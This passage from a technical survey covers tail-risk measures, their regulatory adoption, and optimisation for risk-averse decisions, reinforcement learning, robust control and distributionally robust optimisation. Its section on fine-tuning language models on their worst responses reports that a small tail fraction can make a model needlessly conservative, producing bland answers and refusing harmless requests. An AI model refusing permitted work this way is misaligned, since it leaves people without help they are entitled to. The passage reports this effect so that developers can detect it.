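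The new measure makes little difference if losses are Gaussian, since the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the figures are 2.62 and 2.91, a rise of 11%. For policy B, the figure rises from −0.2 to 7.8. The new measure is clearly better, but B still ranks as safer than A, because the 2.5% tail is larger than the 1.96% at which the ranking changes. The standard also keeps VaR for backtesting.

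Adoption is slow. By autumn 2025, according to BIS's *RCAP on timeliness*, the revised market-risk standards were in effect in nearly 40% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions, compared with about 80% for the credit-risk standards. The position of the main jurisdictions in early December 2026 is as follows:

- Canada and Japan have already put the standards into effect.
- The European Union will start on 1 January 2027, after two postponements. Temporary relief until the end of 2029 includes an optional multiplier for banks whose capital requirement would otherwise rise.
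- The United Kingdom plans to apply the standardised approach, which doesn't use banks' own models, from 2027. It has delayed the internal-model approach to 1 January 2028. IFR (2025) reports that the Bank of England wanted to coordinate with other jurisdictions, given the delay in the United States.
- The United States has not yet adopted the change. Its proposal would replace VaR with expected shortfall, as the law firm Orrick (2026) describes. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote this year, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*. The vote is due on 10 December, writes Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

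Even where the rules apply, few banks calculate expected shortfall for their capital, because most use the standardised approach. The European Commission says worldwide adoption of internal models has been very limited so far. One obstacle is that a bank can include a source of risk in its main model only if it has found enough verifiable prices for it over 12 months. Otherwise it must hold separate capital, and the amount has turned out larger than expected. The EU is temporarily lowering the number of prices required. It has also suspended the consequences of a test that compares the models with trading results, because desks were failing it for reasons not necessarily linked to faults in their models.

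### Matching the measure to the loss

People should not choose the level of a tail-risk measure used to judge their own results. A manager running policy B could report a CVaR of 3.8 by using the worst 5% of outcomes, or 19.8 by using the worst 1%. Whoever would bear the loss should choose the level, or a regulator or board should choose it on their behalf.

Analysts can start from a loss they want the measure to reflect. If CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction p of outcomes, a loss of size D with probability q adds about qD/p to it, provided q is below p. When p is many times larger than q, the loss barely changes the CVaR unless D is very large. Reporting CVaR at several levels makes such a loss visible. Between the worst 5% and the worst 0.1% of outcomes, CVaR stays at 10 for A but rises from 3.8 to 200 for B.

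For a learned policy, the risk level has to be chosen before training. Godbout and Durand studied a common method that tries to learn one policy for all levels at once, and constructed a decision problem where no such policy is best at every level. They recommend training for a specific level instead.

| Situation | Measure | Who should set the level |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a limit costs about the same however far the result goes beyond it, as when a buyer rejects a batch of paper | VaR, or the probability of crossing the limit | Whoever pays for the breach |
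| The cost grows with the loss, and losses from several units add up, as on a bank's trading desks | CVaR at two or more levels | The board or regulator, not the desks |
| Each further loss hurts more than the last, and the loss has a known limit, as with a household's savings | Entropic measure | The household, after seeing what θ implies for its largest possible loss |
| Many independent, limited losses add up and their exact total is hard to compute, as in insurance | EVaR, as a cautious upper limit | The insurer's board or supervisor |
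| One failure could kill someone or end the organisation | Worst case over all credible scenarios | A safety regulator together with the people exposed, who decide which scenarios are credible |
| A reviewer wants to check a forecasting model | VaR with a count of the days beyond it | The reviewer, before seeing the results |

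## Optimising for the tail

Minimising conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at a chosen level is harder than minimising variance, because the outcomes that make up the worst 5% change with the decision. A formula from 1999 solves most of the problem for one-off decisions. It also underlies many methods for policies that act repeatedly, though these policies bring further difficulties.

### A formula for one-off decisions

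Let L be the loss and α the fraction of outcomes that counts as the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

CVaR = minimum over c of { c + E[max(0, L − c)]/α }.

Raising c by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(L > c)/α times as much, because only losses above c contribute to the second term. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of losses lie above c, so the minimum is where c equals the value-at-risk (VaR). The second term is then the average excess over VaR among the worst fraction α of losses, and adding c gives the mean of those losses. For policy B and the worst 1%, the minimum is at c = −0.2002, and the formula gives −0.2002 + 0.001 × 200.2002/0.01 = 19.8, as before.

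B's distribution has jumps, which the 1999 proof excludes for simplicity. Rockafellar and Uryasev extended the theory to such distributions in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). This matters in practice because any distribution over a finite list of scenarios has jumps.

The formula saves the most work when the decision x varies too, because an optimiser can minimise over x and c together without first finding the VaR of each candidate decision. If the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of x, the combined expression is also convex, so any local minimum is the best overall. VaR calculated from scenarios can have many local minima.

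With n equally likely scenarios, the expectation becomes an average, and a new variable uₖ stands for the excess in scenario k:

minimise c + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/(αn)

subject to uₖ ≥ 0 and uₖ ≥ Lₖ(x) − c for every k.

For a portfolio, each loss Lₖ is a weighted sum of the assets' returns, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of scenarios. If the scenarios are not equally likely, their probabilities replace 1/n.

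### A small portfolio

Suppose an investor divides money between two independent funds, each gaining 1% a month on average. The steady fund gains 1.5% in 95% of months and loses 8.5% in the other 5%. The variable fund gains 6% or loses 4% with equal probability. Given these four scenarios, the programme minimises CVaR over the worst 5% of months by putting half the money in each fund. The portfolio then loses 6.25% if both funds lose, loses 1.25% if only one does, and gains 3.75% if neither does. The best c is 1.25, and since both funds lose in 2.5% of months, the CVaR is 1.25 + 0.025 × 5/0.05 = 3.75.

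| Portfolio | Share in the steady fund | Standard deviation | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fund only | 100% | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| Minimum variance | 84% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Minimum CVaR | 50% | 2.7 | 3.75 |
| Variable fund only | 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Compared with minimising variance, minimising CVaR nearly halves the tail loss but raises the standard deviation by 36%. The mean return stays the same here because both funds have the same mean. Funds usually have different means, so the investor adds a minimum mean return to the programme as a constraint. Solving the programme for several minimums shows how much mean return the investor gives up for each reduction in CVaR.

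The main danger is fitting the portfolio to noise in the scenarios. If they come from 24 months of records, there is a 29% chance that the steady fund had no losing month. The programme then puts everything into that fund and estimates the average of the worst months as a gain of 1.5%, when the true figure is a loss of 8.5%. Typical signs are weights that jump when an analyst removes a few scenarios, and a CVaR that is much worse on new data. Such noise probably also affected Rigamonti's minimum-CVaR portfolios.

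Anyone who implements the method can test it on Gaussian returns, where it should give the minimum-variance portfolio with the same mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this as a benchmark for a portfolio of S&P 500 shares, long-term US government bonds and small-company shares, with a required return of 1.1% a month. The minimum-variance portfolio had a standard deviation of 6.2%, which implies an average loss of 11.6% in the worst 5% of months.

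### Why a sequence of decisions needs a memory

Suppose an agent first loses 0 or 10 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain loss of 1.5 and a gamble that loses 10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. If CVaR is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes, taking the gamble gives a CVaR of 11 for the whole episode, compared with 11.5 for the certain loss. The gamble is better because episodes that start with a loss of 10 already make up the worst half. In those episodes the agent should minimise its average loss, and the gamble loses only 1 on average. Evaluated on its own, the gamble has a CVaR of 2, so an agent that considered only the second step would choose the certain loss.

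The best action depends on earlier losses, so ordinary backward planning fails, as it does with a variance penalty. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a remedy in 2011. If c in the formula is fixed, the task is to minimise the expected amount by which the total loss exceeds c. The best action then depends only on the current state and the remaining budget, which is c minus the losses so far. Ordinary backward planning works once the budget is added to the state, and an outer search finds the best c. In the example, c is 10 and an early loss reduces the budget to zero. Every further loss then counts in full, so the agent takes the gamble.

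After a lucky start the agent has a budget of 10, and nothing it does with that budget affects the CVaR, so it could waste 9 in every lucky episode without lowering its score. Waste in good episodes is therefore a sign of a pure tail objective. Giving the mean a small weight in the objective removes this waste.

The budget also makes learning difficult, because the agent receives its only penalty at the end of the episode. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) penalise each step for the overshoot it adds. If the budget c is 10 and the losses are 6, 3, 4 and 2, the old method gives penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 5, while theirs gives 0, 0, 3 and 2. Both total 5, so the best policy is the same. The change also fixes a problem in tasks without a fixed end, where repeated updates with no reward along the way can shrink every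 estimate to zero.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that is penalised 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and that sometimes moves in the wrong direction. With 5,000 budget levels, a single run produced policies for every tail fraction from 1% to 100%. For small fractions, these policies had a better CVaR than one trained on the average. When the tail fraction fell to about 50–60%, the robot switched to a longer, safer route, which used more fuel on ordinary trips. The test did not compare the method with another tail method, and the map was small enough for the agent to store a value for every case. For a given grid of budgets, the bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the tail fraction, so rarer tails need finer grids to keep the same guarantee.

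### What the dual method cannot do

A budget is awkward to store because losses can be any size, so from 2015 many researchers tracked a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. The idea comes from another way to calculate CVaR, in which an adversary may multiply the probability of any episode by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary shifts as much probability as possible to the worst episodes, and the resulting mean is the CVaR. The *dual* method divides this shift among the steps, and after each step it multiplies the risk level by the factor the adversary has just used.

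Godbout and Durand explain why this can fail, using an example that Hau and colleagues published in 2023. The tail is the worst half of episodes, and the first step leads to a good or a bad branch with equal probability. In the bad branch, the policy takes action 2 if the risk level is 50% or less and action 1 if it is higher. The dual calculation leaves the branch probabilities unchanged, so the level stays at 50% and the policy takes action 2. But the worst half of these episodes is the entire bad branch. To represent that, the adversary would have to double the branch's probability, which would raise the level to 100% and switch the policy to action 1. The calculation cannot represent the true worst half, so it makes the policy look safer than it is.

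A better algorithm can't remove the conflict. In the same example, initial levels of 25%, 50% and 75% can all lead to the bad branch at a level of 50%, but the best action there is different for each, so a rule that uses only the state and the current level can't be right for all three. A budget in units of loss avoids the problem. The dual calculation is also accurate for policies that ignore the risk level. Anyone who inherits a policy trained with the dual method should simulate it and calculate the CVaR from the episodes.

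### Caution that accumulates

A *nested* measure applies CVaR at every step to the immediate loss plus the value already calculated for the future. Planning can therefore work backwards without an extra variable, and a plan that is best at the start stays best later.

The drawback is that the caution accumulates across steps. Suppose each of ten independent steps has a 5% chance of losing 1. At each step the worst 5% of outcomes is a loss of 1, so the nested value is 10. The mean total loss over the worst 5% of episodes is only 2.25, and a loss of 10 has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Using a nested measure also means rejecting the gamble in the earlier example, because the nested value is 12 when the true CVaR is 11. Muni and colleagues note that nested measures often lead to overly conservative behaviour. A reviewer can detect this excess caution by comparing the calculated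 risk with the CVaR of simulated episodes. A nested measure may still be right if a different person bears the loss at each step.

Similar pessimism arises when an agent is unsure of its model. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that averages over the worst fraction of plausible models at every step. The agent undervalues its policy, but the error shrinks with the square root of the data, so four times as much data halves it. Averaging over the worst 1% of models instead of the worst 5% increases the error by about 30%. The agent becomes less cautious about its model as it learns, but it should stay cautious about chance events.

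### Why learning from the worst episodes is slow

The usual learning method runs a batch of episodes and keeps only the worst fraction α. It then makes the actions in each kept episode less likely, in proportion to how far that episode's return fell below the tail's threshold. At α = 5%, the method discards 95% of the data. If the agent finds a much better strategy by luck, that episode is not in the tail, so the agent learns nothing from it. Researchers call this problem *blindness to success*.

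Learning can also stop. In a batch of 20 episodes, the worst 5% is a single episode. In the simplest version of the method, that episode also sets the threshold, so its shortfall is zero and the policy doesn't change. The same happens if all the tail episodes have equal returns, as when an untrained agent wanders in a maze until time runs out.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all smaller tail fractions. VaR has a step-by-step recursion if the agent tracks a changing quantile level, so every step of every episode can contribute to learning. They combine a VaR update with the usual CVaR update. Both updates optimise the same objective, and the weight on the VaR update can fall to zero during training.

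They compared the mixture with plain CVaR learning and several recent alternatives, using 20 episodes per update and ten training runs. One test was a maze whose short route crossed a square with a very noisy reward. Plain CVaR learning failed to find a reasonable policy. *Return capping*, a 2025 method that ignores any return above a threshold, earned high returns but did not always settle on the safe route, even though it was given the correct threshold. The mixture quickly settled on the safe route. In a version of the earlier landing task, the mixture had the highest CVaR and was the only method that ended with nearly all landings on the left, away from the noisy reward.

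In the lander task and a similar pendulum task, the noise averages zero, so an agent can avoid it without necessarily lowering its average reward. These tests show faster learning but provide little evidence about how much reward caution sacrifices. Like the earlier experiments with variance penalties, they also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Whether the new VaR update converges from an arbitrary starting point is still unknown.

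### Agents that freeze

A cautious agent may also learn to do nothing. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze where the agent maximises reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate safety cost below 5. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. With a 15% chance of a guard, its average cost is 4.7, but the mean of its worst 5% of outcomes is 20. The long route always costs 4, so it is the right choice. An existing risk-averse method found it in only 60% of training runs, and in 30% when the chance of a guard was 10%. In other runs the agent took neither route, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one and explored too little to correct this.

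Their remedy is to explore optimistically. The agent trains several estimates of reward and cost. Where they disagree, it assumes a higher reward and a lower cost while exploring, but its final policy stays cautious. Success rose to 100% and 80%. With ten runs per setting, the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The maze also contained a small bonus to draw agents towards the long route, because agents in early experiments got stuck in a corner.

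They also tested simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles, and a building that had to stay comfortable through random power cuts while drawing little from the grid. The table shows the CVaR of the safety cost over the worst 25% of episodes for the robots and the worst 5% for the building.

| Task and cost limit | Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 10 | Risk-neutral | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
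| | Risk-averse | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| | With optimism | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| Press a button, 10 | Risk-neutral | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| | Risk-averse | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| | With optimism | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Run a building, 720 | Risk-neutral | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| | Risk-averse | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| | With optimism | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

Caution reduced the optimistic agent's reward by 7% in the first task and 23% in the second. In the building, it more than doubled the penalty for using the grid. These figures probably overstate how much performance is lost by controlling the tail, since the risk-neutral agents broke the limit even on average. Optimism recovered some reward, but for the robots the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. Optimism does not guarantee safety during training, so the agent should explore in a simulator. A reviewer can detect freezing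 by checking how often the agent completes its task, because an agent that never moves may still score well on safety.

### Exponential utility in practice

The entropic measure discards no episodes, because it weights every loss by its exponential. When rewards are not discounted, it also has an exact recursion, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Jonnalagadda and colleagues discount later rewards and keep the same risk parameter at every step, so their method optimises a nested version of the measure, which stays close to the original when risk aversion is slight.

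On a grid beside a cliff, the risk-averse agent kept furthest from the edge and took 17.0 steps on average, compared with 15.5 for the risk-neutral agent. Agents trained on the worst 10% of returns (CVaR) kept no consistent distance, and two of the three methods took shorter routes of 14.2 and 14.5 steps. Moves on this grid always go as intended, so a policy that reliably walks along the edge has no tail risk in the simulator, and these results don't show that CVaR failed. The extra distance from the edge would be useful if the real agent could slip.

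In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the agent saw only the patient's current blood glucose and had no information about meals. The risk-averse agent kept an adult patient stable, while a risk-neutral one gave so much insulin that the simulated patient would have died. The reward already penalised dangerously low glucose severely, so a well-trained risk-neutral agent should have avoided it too. The difference between the agents may therefore be due as much to the training as to the risk measure.

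The portfolio test was less favourable to the paper's method. On data from 2021 to 2023, the version that had performed best in 2020 gained 22%, and its largest fall from a peak was 23%. A CVaR method that models the whole distribution of returns gained 47%, with a largest fall of 19%. The risk-neutral version of the paper's method lost 90% after borrowing heavily to build up its positions, which the test allowed.

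Estimates of the entropic measure also tend to be too optimistic when data are scarce. For policy B at θ = 0.05, a sample without the rare loss gives an estimated gain of 0.2 instead of a loss of 62.7. If the estimated risk rises with each larger sample, the tail is probably still missing from the data.

### A controller with an explicit solution

Linear-quadratic control is one of the few sequential problems that still have a formula for the solution when tail protection is added. In 2020 the control theorist Anastasios Tsiamis and co-authors added a limit on how unpredictable the squared-deviation penalty may be from one step to the next, as measured by its variance. This variance is large when rare shocks cause very large penalties.

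A simplified case shows how it works. Suppose the controller can freely choose the predicted deviation m, and a shock w with mean zero is then added. The penalty is (m + w)², which differs from its own mean by 2mw + w² − σ², where σ² is the variance of w. Squaring and averaging gives

variance of penalty = 4m²σ² + 4mS + constant,

where S is the mean of w³. If each unit of this variance costs μ, the controller minimises m² + μ(4m²σ² + 4mS), and the best choice is

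m = −2μS/(1 + 4μσ²).

The objective is still quadratic, so the full problem has a solution much like the ordinary one. The controller puts more weight on keeping the state small and shifts its target slightly away from the large shocks.

For example, let the shock be +9 with probability 10% and −1 otherwise.

| Aim m | Usual penalty | Worst penalty | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
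| −1 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| −2 | 9 | 49 | 13 |
| −4 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The first step reduces the worst penalty by 21% and raises the mean by 11%, which is often a good trade-off. In the last row the penalty is perfectly predictable, but it is 25 times the usual penalty under the ordinary controller. A designer who tightens the limit too far therefore returns to the original problem of pursuing steadiness however large the penalty becomes. A growing permanent offset from the target shows that this is happening.

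S depends mostly on rare shocks, so an estimate from a short record may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. If the shocks are symmetric, S is zero and only the stronger feedback remains. As with Doyle's plant, stronger feedback can reduce how much delay the loop tolerates, so the designer has to recheck the stability margins.

### Fine-tuning language models on their worst responses

Developers often fine-tune a language model by having it write responses, scoring them with a separate reward model, and training it to raise the average score without moving too far from the original model. The average can be high even if a few responses are very harmful, as long as many others are good. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the CVaR learning method to this problem, using only the lowest-scoring fraction of each batch.

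That approach needs a separate model for each tail fraction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes the tail fraction α as an input, so an operator can choose a small α for medical advice and a larger one for casual conversation. A second network predicts the threshold c from the 1999 formula for each prompt and each α. At α = 5%, each response that scores above the threshold raises it by 1 unit and each response that scores below lowers it by 19, so it settles where 5% of responses score below it.

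In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each level. Adjusting the model's internal parameters according to α worked more reliably than stating α in the prompt. The impossibility result for the dual method doesn't rule out these results, because the model receives the original α throughout, along with everything it has written so far.

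Optimising for the tail can make a model less helpful. Liu and colleagues warn that a small α can make it needlessly conservative in conversation and creative writing. Above the threshold, the tail objective does not distinguish an excellent response from an adequate one, so bland answers and refusals of harmless requests are likely signs of too much caution. A developer should therefore measure helpfulness on ordinary prompts at every available α.

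The method also leaves two tail risks largely unaddressed. First, it takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a dangerous request that makes up one prompt in 10,000 still has a weight of one in 10,000. Taking the tail across a mixed batch gives such prompts more weight when they appear, but most batches will not contain one. Second, the tail consists of responses that the reward model scores badly, so if it gives a harmful response a high score, training on the tail does nothing to make that response rarer.

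## Protecting a decision against a wrong model

Every tail measure depends on probabilities from a model. If the probability of policy B's loss of 200 is 1% instead of the assumed 0.1%, B loses 1.8 on average instead of breaking even, and its CVaR under the assumed model is far too low. Robust optimisation replaces the single model with a set of possible models, called an uncertainty set, and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result over that set.

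### Four steps on a small problem

Suppose a firm divides 100 among three projects. It estimates a yearly profit of 12, 10 and 6 per 100 invested, but these estimates could be too high by up to 12, 6 and 1.

The firm first identifies which estimates may be wrong, here the profits of the three projects. For project i, let aᵢ be the estimated profit, dᵢ the largest error in that estimate, xᵢ the share of the money invested in the project, and zᵢ the fraction of dᵢ that actually occurs, from 0 to 1.

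It then chooses the uncertainty set, which says which combinations of errors to guard against:

- A *box* allows every estimate to be wrong by its full amount at once.
- An *ellipsoid* limits the combined size of the errors, here to z₁² + z₂² + z₃² ≤ 1.
- A *budgeted* set limits their sum to a number Γ. With Γ = 1, one estimate can be completely wrong, or several can be partly wrong.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budgeted uncertainty set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004) because it seemed needlessly pessimistic to assume that every uncertain parameter takes its worst value at once.

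Next comes the min-max problem, which looks difficult because each candidate decision has its own worst case. For these sets, though, a formula gives the worst case directly. The firm maximises the estimated profit Σaᵢxᵢ minus a penalty, which is Σdᵢxᵢ for the box, √(Σdᵢ²xᵢ²) for the ellipsoid, and the largest dᵢxᵢ for the budgeted set with Γ = 1. For larger whole numbers Γ, the penalty is the sum of the Γ largest dᵢxᵢ, which equals

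minimum over t of { Γt + Σ max(0, dᵢxᵢ − t) }.

This has the same form as Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR and also leads to a linear programme. The ellipsoid needs a slightly more general solver.

Finally, the firm reads off the price of robustness, the profit it gives up if its estimates were right all along.

| Set | Split between projects | Profit if estimates are right | Worst profit over the set | Profit if all three are fully wrong |
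|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 12.0 | – | 0 |
| Budgeted, Γ = 1 | 33 / 67 / 0 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| Ellipsoid | 8 / 21 / 71 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Box | 0 / 0 / 100 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If everything is invested in the first project, one wrong estimate can wipe out the profit. Optimising against the budgeted set raises the profit to at least 6.7 if one estimate is wrong, but lowers the estimated profit by 1.3. Optimising against the box halves the estimated profit. Diversification also has no benefit under the box, because a mixture can do no better than its best project when all the projects fail together.

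Smaller sets are easier to justify as the number of uncertain quantities grows. If n errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance that their combined effect exceeds the budgeted penalty is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). For n = 100 and Γ = 30, that is about 1%, so guarding against 30 complete errors is nearly as safe as guarding against 100. For three projects and Γ = 1, the bound is 85%, which is too high to be useful. The bound also fails if the errors are not independent, for example because a recession would hit all the projects at once, and then the box may be the better choice.

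If the dᵢ are the standard deviations of independent profits, the ellipsoid's penalty is the standard deviation of the total profit. An investor who subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is therefore solving a robust problem, though they may not know which errors it covers.

### H-infinity control: the worst disturbance of limited size

LQG control assumes random disturbances. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe H-infinity control as the same problem without the randomness. An imaginary adversary picks the most harmful disturbance within a limit on average power (mean square), and the controller minimises the resulting cost.

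A process with one variable is enough to show the difference. Let y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t) + w(t), where w is the disturbance and the cost per step is y² + u². With the controller u = −ky, a fraction 1 − k of each deviation remains at the next step. Random shocks with variance 1 give an average cost of

(1 + k²)/(1 − (1 − k)²).

For k between 0 and 1, the most harmful disturbance with the same average power is a constant push of 1. It holds y at 1/k, which makes the cost (1 + k²)/k² per step. The table also shows two model errors that the loop tolerates. In the first, the process multiplies its deviation by 1 + e at each step instead of by 1. In the second, it responds b times as strongly to control as modelled.

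| Controller | k | Cost, random shocks | Cost, constant push | Stable for e below | Stable for b below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 | 0.62 | 3.2 |
| Compromise | 0.76 | 1.67 | 2.74 | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| H-infinity | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The compromise raises the ordinary cost by 3% and cuts the worst-case cost by 24%. Pure H-infinity control raises the ordinary cost by 24%.

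A controller that protects against disturbances also tolerates some model errors, because a model error e adds a term e·y to the process that acts like a disturbance. The loop can amplify a disturbance by at most 1/k, so the extra term cannot sustain itself while e/k is below 1. Engineers call this the small-gain argument.

The last column instead favours the ordinary controller. The H-infinity controller reacts more strongly, so it tolerates a smaller increase in the plant's response. The policy u = −y is also the minimum-variance policy for this process. An engineer who doubts the strength of the response has to include that error in the problem explicitly, because a controller described as "robust" may not be robust to it.

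Lee and colleagues study the kind of compromise in the middle row, where random noise and a limited adversary act together. Let γ² be the penalty on each unit of the adversary's power, so that a larger γ means a weaker adversary. They prove upper and lower bounds on the extra cost under ordinary conditions, and both shrink in proportion to γ⁻⁴ when γ is large. A little protection therefore adds very little cost. In the example, raising γ from 2 to 4 cuts the extra cost from 3.4% to 0.16%.

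How much ordinary performance must be given up for protection depends on the plant. The upper bound on this loss rises when the controls have little influence over some part of the state, and a similar bound for estimation rises when the sensors reveal little about it. In simulations, the two problems compounded each other. One simulation balanced a pole on a cart, using a camera that tracked a single point on the pole. The lower that point, the harder it was to infer the pole's angle, and the more ordinary performance the controller had to give up for the same protection. Moving the camera may therefore help more than designing a better controller, much as adding a second sensor did in Doyle's counterexample. The upper bound is too loose to use for deciding how much performance to give up, since in a test on state estimation it exceeded the actual loss by several orders of magnitude.

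*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the ordinary controller did best and the compromise was close behind. When the average disturbance drifted slowly up and down, the compromise beat the ordinary controller, the H-infinity controller and an older mixture of the two. The second result is more interesting because nobody designed the controller for a drifting disturbance and real wind does something similar, but it comes from one simulation of one linear model.

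### When the probabilities may be wrong

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same idea to probabilities. The designer starts from a nominal distribution and minimises the worst mean loss over all distributions within some distance of it, called the radius. In the set used in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), a radius of zero gives the nominal model, and an unlimited radius admits every distribution.

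*Divergences* are a family of distances based on the factor t by which each outcome's probability changes. A divergence is the average, under the nominal model, of a function φ(t) that is zero at t = 1. Relative entropy uses φ(t) = t log t, and the chi-squared divergence uses φ(t) = (t − 1)².

Several tail measures, including CVaR, are worst-case means of this kind. For CVaR, the adversary in the dual method may multiply any probability by up to 1/α. When CVaR covers the worst 1% of outcomes (α = 0.01), the adversary can raise policy B's probability of disaster from 0.1% to 10%.

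The entropic measure has no fixed limit. Instead the adversary may choose any distribution Q but pays for its distance from the nominal distribution P:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θL)] = maximum over Q of { mean of L under Q − (1/θ) × relative entropy of Q from P }.

To see why, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each nominal probability by exp(θL) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Substituting this definition shows that the expression in braces equals the left-hand side minus 1/θ times the relative entropy of Q from Q*. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the maximum is at Q*. If the designer limits the relative entropy of Q from the nominal distribution to log(1/p), instead of subtracting a penalty for it, the worst mean is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR).

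A risk measure can therefore be interpreted by the probability of disaster it assumes. For policy B, whose nominal probability is 0.1%, the assumed probabilities are as follows.

| Measure | Probability of disaster in the worst distribution |
|---|---|
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10% |
| EVaR, p = 1% | 75% |
| Entropic, θ = 0.05 | 96% |

Someone who would never believe a figure of 75% has a good reason to reject EVaR at that level. This reason is much clearer than any they could find in EVaR's abstract definition.

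The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives duality theorems for divergence sets. These turn the adversary's maximisation into a minimisation, so a solver can choose the decision and find its worst case together. For relative entropy within a radius r, this minimisation is of the entropic measure plus r/θ, over the single variable θ.

The link to exponential cost also exists in control. *Deep Forward-Backward SDEs for Min-max Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that minimising an exponential cost is the same as playing against an adversary who acts through the same channels as the noise. The researchers trained a neural network against such an adversary, then tested it with the adversary removed. Compared with a network trained for average cost, it reduced the total variance of the state by 26% for a simulated pendulum with low noise and by 10% with high noise.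 For a quadcopter, the reductions were 16% and 11%. Guarding against the worst disturbance therefore does not always conflict with reducing variance.

### The case for variance

The chi-squared set gives variance its best defence. Write each factor as t = 1 + s. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so s has a nominal mean of zero, and a radius of ρ means that the mean of s² is at most ρ. The new mean loss is μ + E[s(L − μ)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most √ρ times the standard deviation of L, so

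worst mean ≤ mean + √(ρ × variance).

The two sides are equal when s is proportional to L − μ, as long as this doesn't make any probability negative. If the losses are bounded, no probability is negative when ρ is small enough.

Minimising variance among decisions with equal means is therefore the right protection against small errors in the probabilities, even if the distribution is not symmetric or Gaussian. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) works this out for learning from n observations. There, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the worst mean is, with high probability, close to an upper bound on the true average loss.

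They also recommend computing the worst mean instead of adding a variance penalty, because the worst mean is much easier to minimise. If the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the decision, the worst mean is bowl-shaped too, but the standard deviation can have several local minima. In their classification experiments, the robust method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. The method is slightly inefficient when a standard statistical model is correct.

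The worst mean also improves on a variance penalty because it never rejects an option that does at least as well as the alternative in every case. The earlier lottery, for example, pays 1 or, with 1% probability, 101. An adversary can at most reduce the probability of the 101 payment to zero, so the lottery's worst mean is never below 1, the value of the sure payment.

Policies A and B both have a mean of zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 6.33. For a small radius ρ, the worst-case mean loss is 10√ρ for A and 6.33√ρ for B, so B is preferable. At ρ = 1, A already loses 10 for certain and cannot get worse. B's worst-case mean loss reaches 10 only at ρ = 2.5, where its probability of disaster is 5.1%, 51 times the nominal figure. An analyst who is sure that B's true probability of disaster is below 5%, and equally unsure about A, can defend choosing B.

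The weak point is the assumption that we are equally unsure about both policies. A might be a coin that people have tossed for years, while B's 0.1% chance of disaster is an engineer's guess. If A's odds are known exactly, its worst mean is zero, and any doubt about B makes A preferable. If A's chance of losing could be as high as 55%, its worst mean is 1, and B matches that once its chance of disaster reaches 0.6%, six times the estimate. Errors of that size are common for rare events. Using one radius for both policies treats the coin and the guess as equally reliable, so the designer should set a separate range for each.

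Equal amounts of data do not fully solve the problem either. Suppose 1,000 observations of each policy match the nominal odds, so that B's record contains one disaster. A chi-squared radius of 0.0027 (roughly 95% confidence) gives a worst-case mean loss of 0.52 for A and 0.33 for B. But at the same confidence, one disaster in 1,000 observations is compatible with a true probability of 0.47%, which would give B a mean loss of 0.75. The formula understates the uncertainty about B because it relies on a single disaster. This agrees with a theorem of Duchi and Namkoong, which guarantees the exact variance formula (with a probability of about 98%) once there are roughly 180 observations of A or 44,000 of B.

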